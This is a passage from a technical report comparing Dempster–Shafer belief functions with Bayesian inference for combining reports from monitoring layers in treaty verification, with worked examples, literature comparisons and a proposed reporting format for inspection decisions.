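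Der and colleagues prefer belief functions because a full Bayesian calculation requires priors and the joint distribution of all the measurements, which are often unavailable. Arbitrary assumptions about them may bias the result.

But the masses must also be estimated from data. For each type or group, Der and colleagues propose fitting a bell curve to past measurements from the same region, reading off the curve's height at the new event's value, and rescaling the heights to sum to 1. These heights are likelihoods, the same conditional probabilities that Bayes' rule uses for a single measurement. The prototype avoids the joint distribution only by assuming that the measurements are independent, even though two of them use the same part of the seismic signal.

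The Dempster–Shafer method doesn't avoid the prior either. Suppose one measurement assigns a mass of 0.2 to earthquakes and 0.8 to the other four event types as a group. Dempster's rule then multiplies the relative weight of earthquakes by 0.2 and that of each other type by 0.8, as Bayes' rule would. If every measurement divides the types into non-overlapping groups, and the measurements together distinguish all five types, the final masses equal the Bayesian probabilities for equal priors. Equal priors are one of the assumptions that Der and colleagues wanted to avoid.

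Where no past data exist, they suggest taking the masses from a physical model. In their example, when there is no underwater sound signal, they assign a mass of 0.2 to one type and 0.7 to the other four together. This is the closest the prototype comes to an untested layer, and the masses are only as accurate as the model they come from.

Der and colleagues tried the system on two events, using "totally made-up data" that they had designed to agree with published results. The first event consistently resembled a single explosion, and support for that type rose steadily as the system added measurements. The second had contradictory features. Support for an explosion rose with two of the measurements, then fell sharply when three others pointed to other types, and no type ended with much support.

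Even a perfect score on these events would not have shown how well the system detects a treaty violation. None of the five event types is a nuclear explosion, because the nine measurements can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Proving that an explosion was nuclear would normally also require traces of radioactive material.

Der and colleagues also write that conflicting evidence widens the gap between belief and plausibility, and that analysts can take this as a warning that the conclusion is less reliable. This can happen with five event types, but Dempster's rule can never widen the gap when there are only two hypotheses. The gap is then the mass on {V, C}, and a new report changes it from z₁ to z₁ × z₂ / (1 − K), where z₂ is the new report's uncommitted mass. Uncommitted mass doesn't conflict with any evidence, so 1 − K is at least z₂ and the gap can't grow.

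In the three-layer case with a reliability of 0.7, the gap between belief and plausibility is 0.30 after the first layer raises an alarm, 0.18 after the second reports clear, and 0.07 after the third also reports clear. A verifier who treated a wide gap as a warning sign would therefore become more confident with each clear report, even though those reports contradict the alarm.

### Safeguards and treaty design

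The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. In the 1990s it set up Programme 93+2 to find better ways to detect undeclared activities, and a 1995 proposal set out the mathematics for a new information system to support that work. The proposal describes safeguards as gathering evidence to provide assurance that no undeclared activities are taking place, and uses Dempster–Shafer theory to combine evidence from diverse sources.

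In this report's terms, that assurance is belief in compliance, which stays at 0 after ten all-clear reports from untested layers unless the verifier claims a minimum detection rate. The verifier has to base that minimum on evidence about violations, because the theory doesn't supply one. The IAEA at least has real violations to learn from, such as the secret programme that inspectors uncovered in Iraq in 1991.

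Later work applied belief degrees to the judgments of IAEA experts. The agency divides the nuclear fuel cycle into activities, the activities into processes, and the processes into indicators, which experts rate using state declarations, inspections, databases and open sources. Kabak and Ruan (2009), in *A cumulative belief-degree approach for nuclear safeguards evaluation*, propose a way to combine verbal ratings from several experts and illustrate it with a numerical example. This is a reasonable way to handle vague language, but it summarizes the experts' opinions without measuring how often experts who gave such ratings were right.

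*Hints and Evidence* (Newton, 2024), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies belief functions at an earlier stage, when negotiators are still choosing what a treaty should include. Newton objects that current evaluations either ignore the system as a whole or just add up the performance of its parts. New technologies also lack the historical performance data that statistical methods need. Newton therefore uses the theory of hints to compare variations on a simple hypothetical inspection.

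Treating monitoring layers as independent can overstate their combined reliability when they share a component. Suppose two layers each work with probability 0.7, but both send their reports over one data link that works with probability 0.9. Each layer then delivers a correct report with probability 0.63. If the two were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.37², or 0.86. The true probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3²), or 0.82, because a failed link blocks both reports.

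The theory of hints still requires a probability for every assumption, including "this layer would notice a real violation". Some design choices don't depend on that number. For example, adding a second layer can't make detection less likely if the two layers don't interfere with each other. But if inspectors alone would catch 60% of violations, replacing them with two independent sensors improves detection only if each sensor catches more than 37%. Newton's approach can show which of these numbers the negotiators need, but it can't provide them for a technology without a record.

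### When the two methods must agree

None of these projects compared belief functions with a Bayesian calculation on the same evidence. Studies that made that comparison are easier to interpret once we know when the two methods must agree.

Each report has a plausibility ratio, the plausibility of violation divided by the plausibility of compliance, and Dempster's rule multiplies these ratios. In the shortcut given earlier, Pl(V) is X/(X + Y − Z) and Pl(C) is Y/(X + Y − Z), so the combined ratio is X/Y, the product of the individual ratios. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios in the same way. If an analyst sets each report's plausibility ratio equal to its likelihood ratio, and the Bayesian analysis starts from equal priors, both methods will favour the same hypothesis, however much mass is uncommitted.

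In the three-layer case with a reliability of 0.7, the alarm has a plausibility ratio (violation to no violation) of 1/0.3 and each of the two clears has a ratio of 0.3, so the combined ratio is 0.3. A Bayesian with the same ratios and an even prior would put the probability of violation at 0.23, which lies between the belief of 0.174 and the plausibility of 0.248 given by Dempster's rule.

If one method picks the correct hypothesis of two more often than the other, the analyst must have given the methods different information or different priors, or used a combination rule other than Dempster's.

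### Identifying aircraft

The longest-running comparison concerns aircraft identification. Bogler (1987), in *Shafer-dempster reasoning with applications to multisensor target identification systems*, accepted that Bayes' theory is optimal when all sensors report at the same level of detail, but noted that they often don't. For example, one sensor may identify an aircraft's type, while another can identify it only as hostile. Buede (1988), in *Shafer-Dempster and Bayesian reasoning*, disputed Bogler's account of the Bayesian approach, including the claim that it forces all sensors to a common level of detail. A Bayesian can handle the less specific sensor by giving every hostile type the same likelihood.

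Buede and Girardi (1997), in *A target identification comparison of Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer multisensor fusion*, then ran both methods on a wide range of scenarios in which some reports were missing and others belonged to a different aircraft. The Bayesian method approached its long-run answer much faster than the Dempster-Shafer method did.

A method can converge faster without extracting more from the evidence. The whistleblower's log from earlier had masses of 0.6 on violation, 0.1 on compliance and 0.3 uncommitted. A Bayesian who divides the 0.3 equally gets 0.75 against 0.25, a ratio of 3, while the plausibility ratio is only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. With an even prior and five independent reports of this kind, the Bayesian probability of violation is 0.996, while Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.983 and a plausibility of 0.987. The Bayesian probability rises faster only because of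 the equal split, which no observation supports.

Reaching a conclusion quickly is useful if the model of the sensors is right, and scenarios like Buede and Girardi's have to specify how often each sensor errs. It can be dangerous when the layers are untested. When each detection rate was given a separate uniform distribution, only ten clear reports lowered the probability of violation from 10% to 0.018%.

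Peri (2001), in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, comes closer to the verifier's situation by testing what happens when the model is wrong. Each of four simulated targets sends signals in one of two equally likely modes, and the modes of different targets overlap. In one version the signals are spread evenly over each mode's range, and in the other they bunch around its middle. Peri tuned each method for one version or the other, then ran it on both.

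| After five signals, over all four combinations | Bayesian | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of correct identification | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Spread between combinations | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The Bayesian method was more accurate on average, but its accuracy depended more on having the right model. It was less accurate than Dempster–Shafer when its model assumed bunched signals and the real ones were spread evenly. It then gave many ordinary signals a probability near zero, much as each doctor in Zadeh's example did with the other's diagnosis.

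These masses came from a textbook example. When Peri tried another set, for methods tuned to evenly spread signals, the Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer methods did equally well on average if the model was right, and Dempster–Shafer did slightly better if it was wrong. Changing the masses was therefore enough to remove the Bayesian lead. Peri's team then derived its masses from the likelihoods, using the link between plausibility ratios and likelihood ratios. In a later missile defence project, described in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, including Peri, used Bayesian networks.

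The quality of the Bayesian model matters just as much. Earlier work had used the problem of telling a fighter jet from a Boeing 747 to argue for Smets's transferable belief model. Maskell replies with a Bayesian model in which a fighter usually accelerates like a 747 and only occasionally much harder, so gentle readings are weak evidence for a 747. If hard acceleration has an illustrative weight of 1% in the model, a hundred readings near zero lower the probability of a fighter only from 50% to 29%, while one very hard turn makes a fighter almost certain. Clear results from a monitoring layer would be similarly weak evidence of compliance if violations rarely left a trace the layer could detect.

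### Diagnosing a railway fault

*Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis* (Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter, 2017) works through one example with both methods and shows every step. In the example, a fault has reduced the current in a track circuit, which detects trains by passing a current through the rails. The cause is either a rail defect or an electrical disturbance. The evidence is how the current changed over time and whether nearby sections show the same pattern.

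The available knowledge has gaps. For instance, one rule gives a rail defect an 85% chance of causing an exponential change but doesn't specify what happens in the other 15% of cases. In the Bayesian version, Verbert and colleagues start from equal priors and divide such missing probability equally among the remaining options, whereas in the Dempster–Shafer version they leave it uncommitted.

In the first case, where the evidence is nearly complete and consistent, the Bayesian probability of an electrical disturbance is 0.983. Dempster–Shafer gives 0.985 after the remaining uncommitted mass is split equally. Verbert and colleagues then change one rule so that an electrical disturbance always causes an intermittent fault. The Bayesian probability rises only to 0.985, but Dempster–Shafer now assigns 0.718 to an electrical disturbance, 0.052 to a rail defect and 0.207 to conflict, and leaves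 0.022 uncommitted. They suggest that the conflict may indicate an unlisted fault or unreliable evidence.

They acknowledge that part of the difference comes from how each version represents the evidence. One source gives 0.3 to an intermittent fault and 0.7 to "not intermittent", which covers linear, exponential and abrupt changes. Another source then rules out linear and exponential changes. The Dempster–Shafer version moves the whole 0.7 to "abrupt", which makes it the favoured explanation. The Bayesian version had split the 0.7 equally among the three types of change, so "abrupt" had received only 0.233 and "intermittent" is now more probable.

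The published conflict is also too low, because Verbert and colleagues left only the final step unscaled. They had already combined the timing evidence with Dempster's rule, which discarded 0.595 of the mass. Without any rescaling, the total conflict is 0.679. With rescaling throughout, the belief in an electrical disturbance is 0.907 and its plausibility is 0.935. The table uses the fully rescaled calculation to compare the two methods under the same interpretation of the timing evidence.

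| Reading of the timing evidence | Bayesian probability | Belief and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's own | 0.985 | 0.907 and 0.935 |
| Both favour "intermittent", 9 to 7 | 0.985 | 0.948 and 0.977 |
| Both favour "abrupt", 7 to 3 | 0.973 | 0.907 and 0.935 |

Interpreting the evidence the same way in both methods narrows the difference between their results but doesn't remove it. The remaining difference comes from the gaps between belief and plausibility, which the Bayesian version divides equally and the Dempster–Shafer version leaves open. If the Bayesian calculation used the plausibilities as likelihoods, its result would be 0.909, which is inside the Dempster–Shafer range.

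Verbert and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods when the information is almost complete and consistent, and find the Dempster–Shafer result more informative when it is incomplete or conflicting. By that standard, a verifier with untested layers has reason to use belief functions. Belief functions would give the verifier a clearer record of what information is missing, but not necessarily a more accurate diagnosis. The study did not score either method's answer against a known fault.

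They also count the numbers an analyst must supply for each method. To relate two variables that each have two values, a Bayesian network needs four conditional probabilities, and a mass function may need up to 15 masses. A monitoring layer fits this case because it either alarms or reports clear, and the party either violates or complies. The four Bayesian numbers reduce to f and d, and the verifier knows f but not d. The 15 masses give the analyst more ways to describe ignorance about d, but the analyst must still justify each mass.

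### Mapping a building

*Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (February 2026) compares the two methods on robots that map a building by dividing the floor into cells and judging from repeated sensor readings whether each cell is occupied. It reports that the Bayesian method did better in all 15 runs on each of three measures: the share of cells classified correctly, the sharpness of boundaries, and the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes. Across all the conditions tested, the Bayesian method led by 0.1% to 2.2% in cell accuracy and 7% to 29% in boundary sharpness. The paper also includes tests on real recordings from two buildings.

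Most of the errors were at boundaries, where readings conflict. Dempster's rule gave marginally more confident results inside open or solid areas. The paper attributes the Bayesian advantage to rescaling by 1/(1 − K) slowing Dempster's rule down. But rescaling divides both plausibilities by the same number, so it can't change which of the two hypotheses is more plausible. The conversion of readings into masses is a more likely cause, and the paper concludes that the sensor model was a confound.

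The paper lists PCR6 and the Dubois–Prade rule as untested alternatives for highly conflicting evidence. But with only two hypotheses, the Dubois–Prade rule is identical to Yager's, which the paper discusses.

A robot has a much easier task than a treaty verifier because it scans the same wall many times, and engineers can compare its map with the building to learn how often the sensor misses something.

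### Sensors with uncertain detection rates

*Analysis and Comparison of Probability Transformations for Fusing Sensors* is the closest match to the verifier's problem and deals with sensors whose detection performance is uncertain. It builds on a method by Davey, Legg and El-Mahassni that uses Smets's transferable belief model. That method leaves some mass uncommitted after fusion if the prior probability of a target is uncertain. The paper converts the result into probabilities in several ways and compares these probabilities with Bayesian answers based on random priors, which themselves follow a probability distribution.

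When a Bayesian judges a single party, only the average of a random prior matters, so a uniform distribution on the prior has the same effect as a prior of 50%. With that prior and separate uniform distributions on the detection rates, the probability of violation is 73% in the three-layer case and 0.16% in the ten-layer case. Belief functions with the monotone-alarm assumption and no prior gave ranges of 0.95 to 1 and 0 to 1 for the same cases. The answers differ because the Bayesian assumes an average detection rate of one half, while the belief-function analyst assumes only that d is at least f.

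Bayesian methods can also allow for unreliable sensors. *Data fusion and sensor selection from imperfect sources* (El-Mahassni) extends Bayesian fusion to sensors whose reliability depends on their environment. An untested layer has no reliability data from one such environment, a site with a real violator.

Defence researchers often prefer belief functions for a different reason. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), an Australian defence report, says that belief functions don't need precise fixed priors, but that statisticians still dispute what a belief mass means. Avoiding a prior is useful when the parties can't agree on one, but it doesn't help with the ten clears, whose value as evidence depends on the detection rates.

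A new simulation could not settle which method is better for untested layers, because its programmer would have to choose the detection rates. If 10% of simulated parties violate, a Bayesian with separate uniform distributions predicts about 2 violators among every 10,000 parties with ten clears. That prediction is right if the programmer sets every detection rate to 0.5, but there are about 600 violators if the programmer sets them all to 0.1. A verifier who treats the clears as vacuous would pass both tests, but only because a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 are compatible with any number of violators.

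## Turning the combined judgment into a decision that both parties can examine

A verifier who has combined the reports still has to decide whether to act on them. Suppose the treaty allows a special inspection, a short-notice search of the whole site that always exposes a violation if there is one. The inspection carries a loss of 1 whatever it finds, and a missed violation carries a loss of 20. If the probability of violation is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20 × p, so the verifier should inspect when p exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

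The Bayesian answers to the three-layer case, all with a prior of 0.10, disagree about what to do.

| Treatment of the detection rates | Probability of violation | Expected cost of doing nothing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every layer | 2.2% | 0.4 | do nothing |
| Separate uniform distributions | 23.5% | 4.7 | inspect |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 71.1% | 0 to 14.2 | unclear |

The prior is already above 5%, so a verifier with no reports would inspect. Reports from the layers can make an inspection unnecessary only by lowering the probability below 5%, and that depends on how much evidence the clear reports provide.

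### From a belief function to a single probability

A belief function doesn't give a single expected loss, because some of its mass belongs to no single hypothesis. *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) uses belief functions to weigh evidence and converts them to probabilities only when a decision is due. Its pignistic transformation divides the mass on each set equally among the set's members. With a reliability of 0.7 for every layer, Dempster's rule left 0.174 on {V}, 0.752 on {C} and 0.074 on {V, C}. Half of the 0.074 goes to violation (V), which brings its probability to 21.1%.

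In *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, Cobb and Shenoy (2003) prefer the plausibility transformation, which rescales the plausibilities of the single hypotheses so that they sum to 1. The plausibilities here are 0.248 for violation and 0.826 for compliance, so the probability of violation is 0.248/(0.248 + 0.826), or 23.1%.

Both results favour inspection, but neither calculation used the prior of 0.10. The transformations introduced their own prior, since both convert a vacuous mass function into a 50% probability of violation. According to *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion*, the most popular transformations all meet a minimal criterion of turning total ignorance into a uniform distribution. In the ten-layer case, ten clears leave the mass function vacuous under the monotone-alarm assumption, so a verifier who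 converted it would assign a 50% probability of violation to a party that every layer had cleared.

We can replace the hidden prior in the plausibility transformation to see its effect. In the discounted three-layer case, the plausibility ratio is 0.3, which gives a 23.1% probability of violation under the hidden prior of even odds. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the odds of violation are 0.3/9 = 0.033, or a probability of 3.2%, and the verifier should do nothing. Changing the prior alone therefore reverses the decision. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* finds a similar prior behind the pignistic transformation when the evidence only confines an unknown probability to some set. The result can equal what a Bayesian would get from a uniform prior over the possible probabilities.

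Conversion also hides the difference between ignorance and knowledge. Cobb and Shenoy compare three mass functions over three hypotheses. The first is vacuous, the second leaves half its mass uncommitted and divides the rest equally, and the third puts 1/3 on each hypothesis. Both transformations give each hypothesis a probability of 1/3 in all three cases.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the hypotheses. If the verifier lists hidden training and diverted chips separately, then under total ignorance each has a probability of 1/3, and the probability of violation rises from 50% to 67%. Smets accepts this kind of result. He imagines a power-plant guard who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, the first means that one circuit is in one of two states, and the second means that another circuit is in one of three. The guard therefore gives the first circuit's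 first state a probability of 1/2 and the second circuit's first state a probability of 1/3. He then reads on the next page that these two states always occur together, so he has two probabilities for the same event. Smets sees no contradiction, because the guard's belief is 0 in both cases and only the list of possible bets differs. In a treaty dispute, though, whoever drew up the list of violations could change the verdict. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls the choice of how to divide the hypotheses critical and says that analysts often overlook it.

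#### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

Smets's main argument for the pignistic transformation is that averaging mass functions and then converting them to probabilities gives the same result as converting first and then averaging. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two data centres. The verifier knows nothing about the first and is certain that the second complies. The pignistic probability of violation is 50% for the first and 0 for the second, which average to 25%. Averaging the two mass functions before converting also gives 25%. The plausibility transformation gives the same 50% and 0 for the separate sites, but 33% if we average the mass functions first. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept this consistency requirement, but Denœux thinks the argument needs critical re-examination.

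Cobb and Shenoy instead test whether a transformation is compatible with Dempster's rule. If we convert each of the three reports to a plausibility probability and multiply them as a Bayesian would, we get 23.1%, the same as when we combine the reports first and then convert. With the pignistic transformation, converting first gives 15.0% and combining first gives 21.1%. The plausibility transformation's compatibility is a good reason to use it to translate between the two frameworks, but Denœux knows of no argument for basing decisions on it.

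### Deciding with a range

Some decision rules work directly with a range of probabilities. Denœux's review covers many of them, and several give a clear recommendation for the range 0 to 71.1%.

| Rule | Comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | highest expected cost: 1 for inspecting, 14.2 for doing nothing | inspect |
| Best case | lowest expected cost: 1 for inspecting, 0 for doing nothing | do nothing |
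| Hurwicz | a weighted average of worst and best case | inspect if the worst case gets a weight above 0.07 |
| Minimax regret | largest excess over the cheaper act: 1 for inspecting, 13.2 for doing nothing | inspect |
| Maximality | reject an act only if another is cheaper at every probability in the range | either |
| E-admissibility | keep an act only if it is cheapest at some probability in the range | either |

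Maximality comes from Walley and E-admissibility from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Both allow the verifier to conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether to inspect. Neither act is ruled out here, because the range of probabilities includes values above 5%, where inspecting has the lower expected loss, and values below 5%, where doing nothing does.

With only two acts the two rules always agree, but a third act can separate them. Suppose the verifier could send the party a written inquiry, which costs 0.5 and exposes 40% of violations. Its expected cost is 0.5 + 12 × p. This is lower than the expected cost of inspecting when p is below 4.2%, and lower than that of doing nothing when p is above 6.25%. Neither alternative beats the inquiry throughout the range, so maximality keeps it. But the inquiry never beats both alternatives at the same value of p, so it never has the lowest expected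 cost and E-admissibility rejects it. A divided inspectorate might well settle on the inquiry as a compromise, even though no probability of violation would justify it.

The verifier can also pick its answer by choosing the decision rule. In Denœux's example, an investor who knows nothing about the economy compares four shares. Five standard criteria rank the shares in five different orders, and each share comes first under at least one criterion.

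A worst-case rule seems natural for arms control, but it is practical only when someone can defend a minimum detection rate. Without one, under the monotone-alarm assumption and the prior of 0.10, ten clears leave the upper end of the range at 10%, so the verifier would have to inspect. A modest minimum is enough. If each of ten independent layers catches at least 12% of violations, ten clears bring the upper end below 5%.

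### Sure losses and two kinds of belief

The classic argument for basing decisions on probabilities is that betting prices that follow the rules of probability prevent a guaranteed loss. In the discounted three-layer case, the belief in violation is 0.174 and the belief in compliance is 0.752. Suppose the verifier treated these as fair prices for two tickets, each of which pays 1 if its hypothesis is true. An opponent could buy both for 0.926 and collect 1, because one of them must pay, so the verifier would lose 0.074 whatever the party had done.

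Smets accepts that the argument applies to decisions, so betting prices must be probabilities, but he denies that the beliefs behind them must be. The pignistic prices of 0.211 and 0.789 sum to 1, so the opponent's trade no longer works. Denœux notes that Snow questioned whether Smets's scheme avoids sure losses, and that Smets wrote a rebuttal that was never published.

The scheme is less convincing if we follow the prices over time. For a single untested layer under the IR model, with no prior, a ticket on violation costs 50 cents before the report, 97.5 cents after an alarm and 52.5 cents after a clear. The price rises whichever report arrives, which creates the same sure loss that the IR model produced with a prior. The pignistic prices are consistent with one another at any one time, but the prices before a report are inconsistent with those after it.

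Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, traces this kind of failure to the violation of a general principle. If two opposite assumptions lead to two degrees of belief, the belief we hold before knowing which assumption is true should lie between them. Pearl uses the three prisoners puzzle to show that belief functions can violate this principle. One of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be the one. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and we don't know how the jailer chooses if prisoner 1 is guilty. Dempster's rule raises the belief in prisoner 1's guilt from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. If prisoner 1 acted on these beliefs, he might be content to wait for the verdict before he asked, but try to escape after hearing either answer. He would also pay for useless information.

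Pearl's example counts equally against reading belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability. Once the jailer has named prisoner 2, Bayes' rule allows any probability from 0 to 1/2 for prisoner 1's guilt, depending on the jailer's habits. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap between them vanishes although we have learned nothing about those habits. Likewise, the three-layer range became a single value, 71.1%, when we added a prior to the IR model.

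Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, concludes that Dempster's rule is not generally suitable for combining independent observations, or for combining prior beliefs with observations. Cobb and Shenoy, like Shafer, keep the rule but stop interpreting belief functions as bounds on probabilities, an interpretation that Smets blames for many errors in the literature. A verifier therefore can't treat the belief and plausibility from Dempster's rule as the lowest and highest possible probabilities of violation and compare the highest with 5%. It could do this with a range of probabilities from robust Bayesian analysis.

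Pearl interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a hypothesis, but some decisions depend on the probability that the hypothesis is true. When a circuit fails, an engineer wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence rules out every other explanation. The decision about the special inspection also depends on the probability of a violation, since a missed violation results in a loss of 20 whether or not anyone could have proved it.

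Belief is better suited to a formal accusation. Smets describes a murder witness with a reliability of 0.7 who says that the killer is a man. If the killer was equally likely to be a man or a woman beforehand, the probability that it was a man is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The belief is only 0.7, because the other 0.15 comes from the prior, not the testimony. Smets argues that a court must not convict a suspect on crime statistics for the suspect's group. A treaty body deciding whether to declare a state in violation might want the same restriction, even if it uses a prior to decide where to send inspectors.

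### What each party will contest

Once the reports are in, each party knows which assumptions would help it. The monitored party will argue that attestation is poor and the other two layers are excellent, perhaps with detection rates of 0.1 for attestation and 0.9 for the others. With the prior of 0.10, this gives a 0.25% probability of violation. Its rival might propose 0.9 for attestation and 0.2 for the others, which gives 59%. If the power meter had raised the alarm instead, each party would have a reason to reverse its opinion of attestation and power monitoring.

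The parties should agree on limits for the detection rates before they know which layer will alarm. Even then, a state that plans to cheat would benefit from overrating any layer it knows how to defeat, so a minimum detection rate should come from outside testing.

A similar dispute arises over discount rates. With the prior of 0.10 and one reliability for all three layers, the discounted calculation leads to inspection if the reliability is below 0.53. With the even prior implicit in the plausibility transformation, it leads to inspection at any reliability up to 0.95, the highest that the record from compliant sites allows. Parties who overlook that prior could spend months negotiating a discount rate that would not change the recommendation.

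The prior is harder to settle, because no trial could measure it. But the parties don't need to agree on it if they can agree on a threshold for the likelihood ratio. With a prior of 0.10 and a cost ratio of 20, the verifier should inspect when the likelihood ratio of all the reports together exceeds 9/19, or about 0.47. A party that puts the prior at 0.01 but considers a missed violation 210 times as bad as an inspection gets the same threshold. States with very different priors and cost ratios could therefore accept 0.47 as a treaty term.

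### A reporting format

A verifier's report should let a party that rejects an assumption change it and recalculate the result. It should begin with the raw reports from the layers, noting any layer that was out of service, and then give the measured false-alarm rates, followed by the assumption about d and the range of likelihood ratios it allows. It should also state the values of d and of the prior at which the decision changes. The parties must fix the decision rule and the method of combination before the layers' reports arrive.

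| Entry | Three-layer case |
|---|---|
| Raw reports | attestation: alarm; power monitoring: clear; inspection: clear |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 for each layer, measured on compliant sites |
| Assumption about d | at least 0.05 for each layer, with no other limit; layers independent given the truth |
| Range of likelihood ratios | 0 to 20 |
| Probability of violation, prior 0.10 | 0 to 69.0% |
| Value of d at which the decision flips, prior 0.10 | 0.84 if it is the same for every layer (inspect below it) |
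| Prior at which the decision flips | 0.3% at the top of the likelihood range; 1.9% if every d is 0.5; 21% if every d is 0.9 |
| Rule fixed in advance | inspect if any detection rates within the agreed limits give a likelihood ratio above 0.47 |
| Decision | inspect |

The likelihood ratio reaches 20 if attestation catches every violation and the other layers raise alarms no more often than they would at a compliant site. Because the rule uses the worst case, this possibility alone is enough to trigger an inspection.

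The table shows what the monitored party would have had to establish beforehand to avoid this inspection. Even if attestation never misses a violation, the likelihood ratio stays below 0.47 when power monitoring and inspection each catch at least 85.4% of violations. If each of these two layers detected 19 staged violations in a row, that would support the 85.4% minimum at 95% confidence per layer, provided that real violations are no harder to detect than staged ones. An inspectorate could budget for these 38 trials, but the parties would still have to agree on how to stage them.

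The flip values also show which disagreements matter. Suppose the monitored party insists on a prior of 1% and its rival on 30%. If every detection rate is 0.5, the decision flips at a prior of 1.9%, so the two priors lead to different decisions. If every rate is 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 and the flip value is about 1.8%, so the parties don't need to settle whether the layers catch 20% or 50% of violations. Errors in the measured false-alarm rate also matter little. If the true rate for all three layers were 0.036 or 0.064, the limits from 1,000 compliant periods, the flip value of d would move from 0.84 to 0.86 or 0.82.

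A verifier who prefers belief functions can use the same table. Under the monotone-alarm assumption, the three reports give violation a plausibility of 1 and compliance a plausibility of 0.05. Their ratio is 20, the top of the range of likelihood ratios. The verifier should report that ratio with any discount rates and the conflict K, and leave the prior as a separate entry. The pignistic transformation would turn the same mass function into a 97.5% probability of violation, and a reader could not tell how much of that figure came from the alarm and how much from splitting the uncommitted mass equally between violation and compliance.
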